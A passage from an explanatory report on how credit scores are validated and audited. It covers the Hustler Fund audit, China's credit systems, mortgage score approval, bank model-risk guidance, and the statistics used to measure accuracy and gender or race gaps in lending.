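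Kenya Law's *The Public Finance Management (Financial Inclusion Fund) Regulations* (2022), the scheme's legal basis, defines credit scoring as a statistical analysis of creditworthiness and requires the Fund's board to develop a scoring policy. Kenya's Office of the Auditor-General examined the Fund's accounts for the year to June 2025 in its *Report of the Auditor-General on Financial Inclusion Fund (Hustler Fund)* (2026). The auditor found that management had no "credit policy and collection strategy for non-performing loans". It also found no evidence that the board, the ministry or the Treasury had formally approved the Bridge Loan, although the Fund had paid out 5.3 billion shillings through it.

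Phone companies and other service providers handle the loans, repayments and loan records. The Fund has no loan management system of its own and, according to the auditor, cannot check whether the data it receives are complete or accurate. Some faults in the data could distort a rating, but the auditor did not trace their effect on ratings, so the last column below is an inference.

| What the auditor found | Number | Possible effect on ratings |
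|---|---|---|
| Loan accounts marked closed with principal still unpaid | 386,735 accounts | Defaulters may look like people who repaid |
| New loans to customers with a loan outstanding | 26,117 loans | Borrowers may seem more active than the rules allow |
| Registered customers without a loan limit | 4,274,009 people, of whom 38,893 received loans | No rating can have set the size of these loans |
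| Loans to customers with no identity number on file | 104,631 loans | Repayments may be hard to match to the right person |

The Fund's management had attributed an earlier finding about closed accounts to a data extraction error and maintained that borrowers had repaid those loans. If so, the ratings may be right and only the auditor's copy of the data wrong. Nobody can settle the matter without access to the providers' systems. Management told the auditor it planned to commission an outside audit of the providers' processes and data, with a target date of June 2026.

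The nearest thing to a published accuracy claim comes from the Fund's chairman, Habil Olaka. In the annual report, which the Auditor-General reproduces, he cites repayments of 4.27 billion shillings on Bridge Loans of 5.29 billion as evidence that the rating model is effective. That is 81%, the same share as for the Fund's lending as a whole, for which the statement gives repayments of 58.61 billion on loans of 72.27 billion. If the rating picks out better borrowers, one would expect Bridge Loan borrowers to repay a larger share. The comparison is rough, because Bridge Loans were only a few months old and many may not have been due. A proper test would give the default rate in each of the nine rating bands, which the Fund's report does not do.

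In the report, the Fund also puts its national "portfolio at risk" below 15%, which is harder to reconcile with the accounts. The term usually means the share of outstanding lending that is overdue. The auditor calculated that 13.2 of the 15.2 billion shillings borrowers owed had been outstanding for more than a year, although these loans are due within weeks. The Fund may have used another definition, but it does not give one.

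The Kenya Human Rights Commission, a critic of the Hustler Fund, put the default rate higher, at 68.3% by December 2023 (Kajilwa, 2025, *Why civil society wants Hustler Fund scrapped*). The responsible minister, Wycliffe Oparanya, called the commission's report "skewed, elitist, and politically motivated", according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Govt Defends Hustler Fund Against KHRC Report Alleging Failure*. Either way, the figure predates the nine-band rating by a year, so it explains why the Fund wanted a rating but is not evidence of whether the rating works.

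The Fund's published material contains no bias test, and the Auditor-General did not conduct one. A test by age would first need better data. Kenyans.co.ke reported that an earlier audit found customers under 18 and others with birth dates in the future. These gaps will matter more if lenders outside the Fund use the rating. *Good Hustler Fund Repayers Set for Major Credit Boost Under New Plan* (Kamau, July 2026) describes a government plan for commercial banks to lend based on Hustler Fund repayment records. A borrower with a false entry could then receive a smaller loan from a bank as well as from the state.

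### China: credit reports and social credit points

People often call two different Chinese systems "social credit". In one, the central bank, the People's Bank of China, keeps credit reports that list people's loans and late payments, much as a credit bureau does. In the other, government departments record court judgments and breaches of regulations, and some cities have scored residents on their conduct. Clearing an entry in one system does not clear it in the other.

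A bad entry in the central bank's system normally stays for five years after the borrower settles the debt. In December 2025 the bank announced a one-off exception for small debts. Its explanation, *Q&As on the Notice of the People's Bank of China on Arrangements*, sets four conditions:

- the entry is in the central bank's own credit reporting system and concerns an individual
- it dates from between 1 January 2020 and 31 December 2025
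- the single overdue amount is no more than 10,000 yuan
- the borrower repaid in full by 31 March 2026

Someone who missed a payment of 8,000 yuan in 2023 and settled it in February 2026 therefore qualified, but someone who settled the same debt in April has to wait out the five years. More than a million people in the Beijing area alone had bad records cleared by the end of April, according to the news service GMT8 Press (2026).

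Unlike correcting an error, removing these accurate entries deprives lenders of true information and may make it harder for them to tell who will repay. But a small debt from the pandemic years that the borrower has since paid may be a poor predictor of future repayment. The central bank could test this by comparing later defaults among people whose entries it removed with defaults among people who never had such entries.

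The city of Rongcheng, in Shandong province, had the best-known local points system. Under the rules it published in the late 2010s, each resident started with 1,000 points, lost five for a traffic fine and gained 30 for an award from the city. The total determined a grade, with D the lowest, and residents with high grades received benefits such as heating discounts and deposit-free bicycle hire. Rongcheng has since revised its rules.

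Residents could check such a sum more easily than most borrowers can check a credit score. But the points were not presented as a prediction of any particular event. The good citizenship that Rongcheng rewarded has no outcome comparable to default, so nobody could measure the points' accuracy. For the same reason, they were not a credit score in the ordinary sense, even where banks took them into account. Rongcheng could still have compared points by sex or ethnic group, but it does not appear to have published such a comparison.

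The national government has since tried to limit what local authorities record and punish. GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026) reports that the commission, China's main economic planning body, and other departments issued two new lists in April. One sets out 13 categories of information that may enter public credit records, including court judgments, and the other sets out 14 penalties for "dishonesty". People can cite the lists when a city records conduct outside the 13 categories, but their value depends on whether local officials and courts follow them.

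The commission also has new rules on restoring credit, which took effect on 1 April 2026. They allow a company with a negative entry in the public databases to apply for its removal, according to *Corporate Reputation in China*, by the law firm CMS. The commission had introduced trial rules in 2023 on the principle that penalties should not be permanent and that those who correct their conduct can apply to have their records restored (China Justice Observer, 2023). In April, Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) reported a further plan that would create unified rules for public credit evaluations and standard channels for publishing the results. The plan concerns companies and does not amount to a national score for citizens.

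### Asking for what a public body has not published

It may be possible to obtain a public body's unpublished specification through a freedom-of-information request. In the United States anyone can send one to a federal agency without giving a reason, and the agency normally has 20 working days to respond. Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but only if the agency obtained them from a person or organisation outside the federal government.

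The two American scores differ on that condition. FICO owns the formula for the small-business score, so the SBA could refuse to release any details it has. HUD developed TOTAL and described it in the 2003 rule as government property, so Exemption 4 is a poor fit for its equation. HUD might rely on another exemption, such as the one for internal government documents, and the requester could challenge that in court.

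A request for test results is often more promising than one for the formula, because the results would not let a competitor copy the scorecard or a lender game it. An applicant or journalist could ask HUD for its latest validation report, the default rates after "accept" and "refer" results, and any comparison by race or sex. A reply that HUD had no comparison by race or sex would also be useful.

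Kenya's Access to Information Act of 2016 gives citizens a similar right, with a normal deadline of 21 days and an exemption for commercial interests. The Hustler Fund may not hold the relevant records, because the service providers run the systems. But the Act also covers private bodies that use public funds or perform public functions, so a borrower could argue that it extends to the phone companies. China's rules on open government information also allow requests, and exempt trade secrets unless the owner consents or secrecy would seriously harm the public interest.

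Britain's Freedom of Information Act also protects trade secrets and commercial interests, but the public body must weigh them against the public interest in disclosure. A department that buys a scoring tool cannot refuse a request simply because the supplier has marked the contract confidential.

Algorithm registers let people read about the algorithms a government uses without having to request the information. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the British government requires its central departments to publish entries for algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public. Each entry describes the tool's purpose, the data it uses, its supplier, how staff use its results and the risks the department has identified. Departments need not publish the weights, and they can withhold details on grounds similar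 to those in freedom-of-information law. The register does not cover the scores of private banks and credit bureaus.

Departments write their own register entries, so an entry can be incomplete or out of date. It is still useful to people planning a request, who can only ask for a validation report or a supplier's contract once they know the tool exists. An entry for a scheme like the Hustler Fund would at least have to name the companies that supply the system and explain the rating's role in a decision.

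## Testing whether a score predicts default as stated

A validation report compares the scores people received with whether they later defaulted. It usually contains one or two figures for how well the score ranks borrowers, a table of predicted and actual default rates, and a check for changes over time. A score can do well on one measure and badly on another, so a single good figure from an operator is weak evidence that the score predicts default as stated.

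### Ranking borrowers

Take an invented sample of 1,000 borrowers, of whom 900 repaid and 100 defaulted.

| Score band | Repaid | Defaulted | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 180 (20% of repayers) | 60 (60% of defaulters) | 25% |
| Middle | 270 (30%) | 25 (25%) | 8.5% |
| High | 450 (50%) | 15 (15%) | 3.2% |

The most common measure of ranking, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen repayer scores better than a randomly chosen defaulter, with a tie counting as half:

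AUC = P(repayer scores higher) + ½ × P(tie)

Among all possible pairs of one repayer and one defaulter from the sample, the repayer is in a higher band in 60.5% and in the same band in 27%. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.605 + 0.135 = 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The Gini coefficient puts the same result on a scale where guessing is 0:

Gini = 2 × AUC − 1 = 0.48

It adds no information. An operator that advertises 74% and one that advertises 48% may have equally good scores.

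The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (KS) looks for the cut-off that best separates the two groups:

KS = the largest value, over all cut-offs, of (share of defaulters below the cut-off − share of repayers below it)

A lender that refuses the low band turns away 60% of defaulters and 20% of repayers, a difference of 0.40. If it also refuses the middle band, it turns away 85% of defaulters and 50% of repayers, a difference of 0.35. The KS is the larger difference, 0.40. It reflects only the first cut-off, so it overstates how well the score separates the two groups for a lender using the stricter one. AUC has the opposite weakness, because it averages over all cut-offs, including many that no lender would use.

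All three statistics depend only on the order of the borrowers, so they cannot reveal that the predicted default rates are too low.

### Checking the predicted rate

Calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual default rates, needs a separate check for each score band. Suppose an operator states that 2% of the borrowers in a band will default. Of 10,000 borrowers in the band, 260 default, which is 2.6%. Some difference is normal, and the standard error gives its typical size if the stated rate p is right and the band has n borrowers:

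standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000) = 0.0014, or 0.14 percentage points

The observed default rate is 0.6 percentage points above the stated 2%, a gap of more than four standard errors. If the true rate were 2%, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about once in 50,000 tests.

With only 500 borrowers in the band, 13 defaults would also make 2.6%, but the standard error would be 0.63 percentage points, so the result would be compatible with 2%. A small lender may therefore miss an important error, while a credit bureau with millions of files will detect trivial ones, so operators should state in advance how large a gap they will tolerate. They should also expect some false alarms, since about one band in 20 will be two standard errors off by chance.

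The formula assumes that borrowers default independently of each other, but in a recession they do not. The extra 60 defaults could therefore reflect a bad year rather than a flaw in the model. The other bands help to distinguish these explanations. If defaults are 30% above the prediction in every band, the operator can simply raise the predicted rates. If only one band is wrong, the model probably estimates risk poorly for the borrowers in that band.

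Good calibration is not enough either. A score that is the same for everyone can correctly predict the average default rate, but lenders can't use it to choose between applicants. A band's stated default rate can also be right overall but wrong for men and for women.

### Later borrowers and changing populations

A fitted model picks up chance patterns in its development sample. If a few people with three store cards happened to repay unusually well, the model may award points for having three store cards, and this would look like a success if tested on the same people. Testing on a hold-out sample exposes such patterns. But people in the hold-out sample applied in the same months as those in the development sample and lived through the same economy. Testers therefore need borrowers who applied later to see how well the score predicts default when conditions change.

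Testers have to calculate each score from the credit file as it stood on the day of the application. A file retrieved two years later already contains the missed payments that the score is supposed to predict.

Even a very large test can miss a change in conditions. VantageScore (2021) checked its models on 45 million credit files from February 2018 to February 2020. That period ended just before the pandemic, so the test could not show how the scores would perform during the pandemic.

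Because repayment data arrive so late, operators also watch for changes in the scores themselves. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of people in each band at development with the share today, and adds up the results for all bands:

PSI = Σ (share now − share then) × ln(share now / share then)

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large shift. In the invented sample, 24% of people are in the low band. If a tenth of all borrowers moved from the high band to the low band, that share would rise to 34%, but the PSI would be 0.06. The PSI uses no repayment data, so it would not change if default rates doubled in every band. It can serve as an early warning, but operators still need to repeat the ranking and calibration tests on each new year's borrowers.

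### The applicants nobody lent to

Testing whether a score predicts default requires repayment records, and lenders have none for the applicants they refused. If the lender in the example had refused everyone in the low band, testers would see only 720 repayers and 40 defaulters. The AUC would fall from 0.74 to 0.63 and the Gini from 0.48 to 0.25, although the score had not changed. A Gini coefficient for accepted borrowers therefore cannot be compared with one for all applicants.

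Default rates have a different bias. Lenders often accept low-scoring applicants only if they have some other strength, such as a large deposit. These borrowers probably repay more reliably than low scorers in general, so a model fitted to them will underestimate the default risk of the rest. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) concludes that performance on accepted applicants is a poor criterion for choosing between models.

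Reject inference means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. One method, augmentation, gives more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble the refused applicants. It works if people with the same recorded facts repay equally well whether or not the lender accepted them. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reviewed the studies that had tried augmentation and found no significant improvement in any of them.

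Refusals are harder to correct for when lenders based them on something that affects repayment but does not appear in the data, such as an impression from an interview. Any correction then depends entirely on expert judgement, and nobody can test it, as *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) points out.

A lender can get better evidence in two ways, both of which cost money. It can buy bureau data on how refused applicants repaid other lenders, though the data won't cover people whom every lender refused. Or it can lend to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. In the example, 200 such loans to people in the low band would lead to about 50 defaults.

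### How two new mortgage scores won approval

The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac validate credit scores through an unusually well-documented process. If either company requires a credit score, the score must come from a model that the company has approved under an FHFA rule. The rule, eCFR's *Validation and Approval of Credit Score Models* (2019), sets three criteria, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's *Joint Enterprise Credit Score Solicitation* (2020) explains how the companies would test for them.

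| Criterion | What the rule requires | Test announced in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The score ranks borrowers by their risk of not repaying a mortgage | A KS of at least 0.35 |
| Reliability | The score stays accurate through the economic cycle | Loans from March 2009 to February 2010 and from July 2016 to June 2017 |
| Integrity | The model uses relevant data that reasonably cover the borrower's credit history and finances | A review of the data that the model uses, changes or leaves out |

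A loan counted as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within 24 months of the purchase. The companies chose the pass mark after analysing how Classic FICO, the score then in use, performed on the 2016–17 loans. In later rounds, a new model must be more accurate than any score the companies require at the time. Models that pass go on to a second assessment, which covers discrimination, competition and the cost of switching.

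The credit bureaus calculated the new scores from archived files, which did not yet contain the outcome. But the rule defines accuracy purely as ranking, so approval does not certify any default rate. Another weakness is that the companies tested default prediction only on loans they had bought. They used applications that did not lead to a purchase only in their discrimination tests.

It is also unclear what tests on loans from 2009 and 2010 could show. VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T both use trended data, which record how a borrower's balances change over time. According to FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026), these data are reliably available from all three bureaus only from April 2013. The agency does not explain how the companies tested the models on the earlier loans.

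On 24 October 2022 the FHFA announced that both models had exceeded the published thresholds, but its account does not include the KS values. The companies had forbidden applicants to disclose results without permission and placed the discrimination assessments under attorney-client privilege.

Outsiders have been able to run their own tests since July 2024, when the two companies released VantageScore 4.0 scores for tens of millions of past loans. On 1 July 2026 they added FICO 10T scores for loans acquired from April 2013 to September 2025.

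### The dispute over the released data

Prosperity Now's *From Scores to Signals*, a report that VantageScore hosts on its website, compares VantageScore 4.0 with Classic FICO on about 44.7 million loans from 2013 to 2023. Both scores ranked borrowers well. When the analysts sorted borrowers into tenths by either score, each higher-scoring tenth had a lower default rate than the one below it.

During the pandemic, the worst tenth of Freddie Mac borrowers defaulted at 19.6 times the rate of the best tenth when ranked by VantageScore, and at 13.9 times the rate when ranked by Classic FICO. VantageScore (2026) advertised this as "41% Better Risk Differentiation". The difference between the scores looks large because each ratio divides by a very small default rate. If 5% of the worst tenth defaulted under both scores, the best tenth's default rates would be 0.26% and 0.36%, a difference of one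 loan in a thousand.

The loans on which the scores disagree are better evidence. In 111,726 Fannie Mae loans, the borrower had a Classic FICO score of 740 or higher but a VantageScore below 660. Of these borrowers, 5.97% defaulted, compared with 2.81% of all borrowers with a Classic FICO score of at least 740. The group is too large for chance to explain the difference, so Classic FICO missed a real risk. In the opposite cases, where VantageScore was more favourable, default rates were close to average. Strong disagreements affected only about 1% of loans.

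FICO relies on a different comparison, between FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, from *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (2026), which it commissioned from the actuarial firm Milliman. After the July release, Milliman repeated the comparison on 46 million mortgages, using the KS, the Gini and the concentration of defaults in the lowest tenth. FICO's *The GSE Data Is Public* cites the new analysis as confirmation that 10T is the most predictive score. This does not contradict Prosperity Now, which did not test 10T, since VantageScore 4.0 could predict default better than Classic FICO but worse than 10T.

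FICO's *Analyzing the GSE Historical Data* warns that truncation, the selection of loans and the choice of metric can all distort results. The warning is sound and also applies to FICO's own claims. Lenders used Classic FICO to help choose these loans, so the data include few borrowers with low Classic FICO scores, and those few probably had other strengths. As in the example with the missing low band, this makes Classic FICO look weaker than it would among all applicants. The two newer scores played no part in selecting most of these loans, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing either with Classic FICO.

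VantageScore also argues that its model can score about 33 million more people than 10T, nearly 10 million of them at 620 or above. Wider coverage would not show that the scores are accurate. Few of these people are likely to be among the past mortgage borrowers, so the released data can provide little evidence of how well the model ranks them.

Lenders' freedom to choose between scores is also disputed. Under the 2022 plan, lenders would have delivered both new scores with every loan, but since July 2025 the policy has been to let them choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 for each loan. When two equally good scores disagree about a borrower, the borrower's actual risk lies, on average, between them. A lender that always submits the higher score will therefore make its borrowers look safer than they are, even if both scores are well calibrated. The Prosperity Now study finds that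 the one-sided pattern of disagreements reduces this concern, but notes that historical data cannot directly show how lenders will choose. VantageScore nevertheless maintains that the study disproves the "myth" that lenders would game the choice.

### The position in late 2026

Lenders are already using their new freedom. Fannie Mae reported that 37% of conventional applications in its underwriting software included a VantageScore 4.0 score in September 2026, according to Once. At the end of that month, the two companies aligned their upfront fees across the two scores.

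The FHFA plans a pilot of FICO 10T in December 2027, a limited rollout in April 2028 and a full rollout in September 2028. The Federal Housing Administration plans to accept both newer scores from 1 January 2027. In October the FHFA had not set a date for retiring Classic FICO. Baynes (2026), in *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*, describes the overall change as tentatively set for 2028.

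By then, the most recent loans in the 2020 test design will be more than eleven years old. Finkelstein (2026) reports in *Over 70 mortgage lenders now signed up for FICO 10T* that VantageScore has meanwhile released version 5.0. Under the rule, the FHFA decides when to invite new applications.

### What bank regulators expect

Between 2011 and 2026, American banks followed guidance on model risk from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance called for each model to be validated by people with some independence from its developers and reviewed at least once a year. The OCC also issued guidance specifically on credit scoring in 1997.

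On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC withdrew its credit scoring guidance the same day, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still recommends most of the tests described above. Under the guidance, banks should compare predictions with outcomes, monitor models as conditions change and generally validate a model before first using it. Testing may include borrowers from a later period. A bank that buys a score should learn how the developer built it and check whether it remains accurate, even if the developer keeps the code secret.

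But none of this is compulsory. The guidance states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", and it is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. This power protects the bank better than its applicants, because a score that overstates the risk of default causes no loan losses when it turns away people who would have repaid.

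The April guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy. The OCC (2026) has since given its examiners a separate framework for these systems that includes credit decisions, while conventional statistical models remain under the April guidance. In September, state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published their own questions and risk tiers for examining AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

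The European Union's Capital Requirements Regulation imposes a firmer duty on banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. These banks must regularly compare predicted and actual default rates in each rating grade, and analyse the reasons if the actual rate falls outside the expected range. They also publish summary results in their risk reports. The duty does not apply to credit bureaus such as SCHUFA.

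## Measuring gaps by gender and race

Individual complaints can raise a suspicion that a score treats groups unequally, as they did before New York's inquiry into the Apple Card, but testing that suspicion requires comparing many applicants. Most American lenders outside the mortgage market do not know their customers' race, so much of the evidence on credit and race relies on estimates from names and addresses. Even with perfect data, two reasonable measures of the same gap can give opposite results.

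### What lenders may record

The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* generally bars American lenders from asking applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The ban keeps this information from loan officers who might misuse it, but also from anyone who wants to check their decisions.

The main exception is home loans, for which lenders generally must ask about race, ethnicity and sex and report the answers. Small-business lenders will have to collect data on women-owned and minority-owned firms by 1 January 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*. Any lender may also ask applicants about race, ethnicity and sex to test its own compliance, but it must tell them that they need not answer and that it may not hold an answer or a refusal against them. A credit card company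 could use this exception, but it would only have data on applicants who chose to answer.

In the European Union, data protection law restricts "special categories" of personal data, which include racial and ethnic origin but not sex. A European lender can therefore compare men and women under the ordinary rules, but needs a specific legal basis to compare ethnic groups. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, provides one, which has been in its current form since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The earlier version allowed such testing only by companies that provide high-risk AI systems, which include systems for scoring people's creditworthiness. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to companies that use high-risk systems, such as banks that buy credit scores, and to other AI systems, on the grounds that bias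 can arise there too.

The permission, in the EU AI Act's *Art. 4a*, applies only where the data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and it comes with conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- the company limits re-use of the data and protects them with measures such as pseudonymisation
- only authorised people have access, and no other party receives or sees the data
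- the company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends
- it records why it could not manage without them

The ban on sharing makes testing harder for outsiders. A bank probably could not send a university its customers' ethnic origins, but it could run the university's test itself and send it only the totals.

The permission also does not require banks that only use a score to test it for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias, but the amendments postponed that duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A lender that is allowed to use ethnicity data must still obtain them. The usual American method of estimating race relies on census tables of race by surname and by neighbourhood, and Germany has no such tables.

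### Estimating race from a surname and an address

That method is called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It is a proxy method, a way to estimate race or gender when nobody recorded it. The version in the CFPB's *Using Publicly Available Information to Proxy for Unidentified Race and Ethnicity* (2014) became the standard for American lenders. It starts from the racial make-up of everyone with the applicant's surname and adjusts it for where the applicant lives, using Bayes' rule:

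P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The tester calculates the product for each racial group, then scales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are black and 60% are white. An applicant with that surname lives in an area that is home to 4 in every 100,000 black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying each surname share by the matching area figure gives 0.40 × 4 = 1.6 and 0.60 × 1 = 0.6, so the probability that the applicant is black is 1.6 / 2.2, or 73%. If the area's two figures were swapped, the probability would be 14%.

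The rule assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group. If most black people with this surname live in another part of the country, 73% is too high. According to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025), Greengard and Gelman analysed the resulting bias and proposed reducing it with voter files, which show how often each surname occurs in each place.

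A tester can use the 73% probability that the applicant is black in several ways. The tester can count the applicant as 0.73 of a black applicant and 0.27 of a white one, or assign the more likely label. Some testers assign a label only above a threshold such as 80%, which would leave this applicant out.

BISG's accuracy depends on whether it is used to estimate group totals or to label individuals. Zhang (2018), an economist at the OCC, compared several proxy methods with the race that mortgage applicants had reported, and BISG did best. In the CFPB's own test, the summed probabilities overestimated the number of Hispanic applicants by 4%, according to Rata Associates' *BISG Proxy Methodology* (2026). But a study commissioned by a lenders' association reported high error rates when it used the 80% threshold to label individuals (summarized in Inside Mortgage Finance's *AFSA Study Disputes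 Bureau’s Indirect Auto Finance Methodology*). The association had an interest in that result, since the CFPB was using BISG against car lenders. However, Marc Elliott, who led the development of BISG, also said it was designed for large groups and that guessing one person's race is "an inherently harder question", according to Auto Finance News.

Errors in labelling applicants' race can cancel out when counting the size of each group but still distort a comparison of approval rates. Suppose a lender approves 50% of black applicants and 70% of white applicants, the groups are equally large, and the tester labels 80% of each group correctly and the rest as the other group. The people labelled black will have an approval rate of 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 54%, and the people labelled white 66%, so the measured gap will be 12 percentage points instead of 20.

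Errors can also exaggerate a gap. Black applicants are easiest to identify with BISG in mostly black areas. If those applicants are poorer than black applicants elsewhere, and lenders refuse them more often, then the people labelled black will seem worse off than black applicants as a whole. *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021), which compared BISG with commercial demographic data for about half of the US credit population, concluded that the available data were not good enough for this kind of analysis.

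Testers usually estimate gender from first names, using the share of women among people with each name. This works well for Mary and John but badly for Jordan and Taylor, and for names such as Andrea, which is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's in Italy. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) used loan data in which gender was unknown for 17% of borrowers and race for 14.6%. Borrowers of unknown gender defaulted more often (12.3%) than those whose names suggested men (11.8%) or women (10.5%). Because the borrowers of unknown gender are not a random sample, a comparison that leaves them out may be somewhat inaccurate.

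### Several measures of one gap

In a hypothetical example, a lender has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and we know which of them would repay, including those it refuses.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 850 |
| Approved | 700 | 600 |
| Approved and repay | 630 | 564 |
| Approval rate | 70% | 60% |
| Share of good payers approved | 79% | 66% |
| Share of would-be defaulters approved | 35% | 24% |
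| Default rate among approved borrowers | 10% | 6% |

The adverse impact ratio is one group's approval rate divided by that of a comparison group:

adverse impact ratio = 60% / 70% = 0.86

A common benchmark, the four-fifths rule, comes from American hiring guidelines and treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. This lender passes with a ratio of 0.86, since it approves 60% of women and 70% of men. But the rule is only a screening tool, and its result depends on which outcome the tester counts. The gap looks larger when measured by refusals, because the lender refuses 40% of women and 30% of men, which makes women a third more likely to be turned away.

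The ratio also depends on the cut-off. The standardised mean difference avoids this by comparing the scores themselves:

standardised mean difference = (women's average score − men's average score) / standard deviation of scores

If men average 600 points, women average 586 and the standard deviation is 50, the standardised mean difference is −14 / 50 = −0.28. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a cut-off of 574 would approve 70% of men and about 60% of women, as in the table. If the lender raised the cut-off to 664, it would approve 10% of men and 6% of women. The adverse impact ratio would fall to 0.59, far below the benchmark, even though the scores had not changed. Because the ratio depends on the cut-off, a company that sells a score to many lenders can report a standardised mean difference for it but not a single adverse impact ratio.

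Neither of these measures takes account of who would repay. The share of good payers approved does, and the lender looks worse on it. Among applicants who would repay, the lender approves 79% of the men but only 66% of the women, so it turns away 170 of these men and 286 of these women. In this example, women get fewer loans than men even though they are better risks as a group.

Calibration by group means that a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group. On the invented scorecard from the start of the report, 580 points predict a default rate of 11%. If 13% of men and 9% of women with 580 points default, the score understates the risk for men and overstates it for women. The totals in the table cannot show this because they do not include each person's points.

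### Why the measures conflict

Even a perfect score would not satisfy all of these measures. In each group, a lender using one would approve everyone who would repay and no one who would default, but it would approve 85% of women and 80% of men. To equalise the approval rates, it would have to refuse 50 women who would repay or lend to 50 men who would default.

Real scores are imperfect, which creates a further conflict. Suppose the lender approves 72% of good payers in both groups, or 576 men and 612 women, and one in 13 approved borrowers defaults in each group. The lender must then also have approved 48 men and 51 women who will default. Since 200 men and 150 women would default in total, it approves 24% of the men who would default and 34% of the women who would. If the groups differ in the share of people who would repay, a lender with an imperfect score can equalise any two of these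 three rates but not all three, as long as it approves some good payers and some defaulters.

Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, sort the usual measures into three families. The first compares groups' approval rates, the second compares their error rates among people with the same actual outcome, and the third compares how reliable predictions are for each group. They propose comparing the distribution of prediction errors instead, which requires no cut-off. All four models they built from US mortgage data failed this test. But public mortgage data record whether the lender approved the loan, not whether the borrower repaid, so a test on these data measures how well a model reproduces lenders' past decisions for each group.

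Choosing a measure is partly a choice about whom to protect. Equal approval rates for good payers matter most to reliable applicants who fear a refusal, while calibration matters more to borrowers whose interest rate depends on their predicted risk. Calling a score "fair" tells the public very little unless the operator names the measure and gives the figures for each group.

### The good payers nobody can see

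In practice, nobody knows that 850 of the women would repay, because the lender refuses 400 of them. Testers who want to compare how good payers are treated therefore need reject inference, despite its problems.

In *Check Your Bias!*, a guide for lenders from the non-profit Women's World Banking, Mirpourian, Fu and Kelly suggest two ways to identify applicants who were wrongly refused. The first fits a model to approved borrowers, applies it to refused applicants, and counts those with a predicted risk below 10% as wrongly refused. The second matches each refused applicant with similar approved borrowers and counts the refusal as wrong if fewer than half of those borrowers had trouble repaying. These thresholds are so far apart that the two methods could easily give different numbers of wrongly refused women from the same records. The guide says lenders can adjust the thresholds to their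 own tolerance for risk. That is reasonable for internal use, but it also lets a lender choose the more flattering result.

Women's World Banking used such methods to audit lenders in India, Mexico and Colombia and was surprised to find all three "mostly fair". The lenders had volunteered, so they may be better than average. The guide's scorecard is also lenient. It has six yes-or-no questions on whether men and women fare equally in areas such as approval, loan size and interest rate, after allowing for three or four facts that the lender selects. Five yes answers count as "little to no bias", so a lender could refuse women far more often than similar men and still get the top rating.

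### What default rates can hide

Default rates among approved borrowers are much easier to obtain. In the example, 6% of approved women and 10% of approved men default. This gap does not by itself show that the lender holds women to a stricter standard, or that treating them like men would mean accepting riskier women until the default rates matched.

But the lender may be applying the same standard to everyone. Suppose its predictions are accurate and it refuses anyone with a default risk above 20%. Of the women, 600 have a risk of 6% and 400 a risk of 28.5%. Of the men, 700 have a risk of 10% and 300 a risk of about 43%. This lender would produce every figure in the table, including the gap between good payers, while treating people with the same risk alike.

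A biased score could produce the same table. Perhaps 200 of the 400 refused women have a true risk of 7%, but the score puts them above 20%, while the other 200 have a true risk of 50%. As before, 286 of the 400 would have repaid.

Default rates alone can't show whether a lender holds men and women to the same standard. That standard shows in how the lender treats applicants close to the cut-off, but a default rate averages over everyone approved, including people who were never close to it. Statisticians call this problem inframarginality. To check for different standards, a tester would have to compare men and women with the same predicted risk, which would require the lender to share its predictions.

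### An audit of 79,251 loans

Coots and colleagues avoided part of this problem by looking at profits. They obtained data from an American online lending platform that approves and prices unsecured personal loans without human involvement. The main sample includes 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and every payment the borrowers made. Unusually for outside researchers, they also received all the borrower information that the platform's model used.

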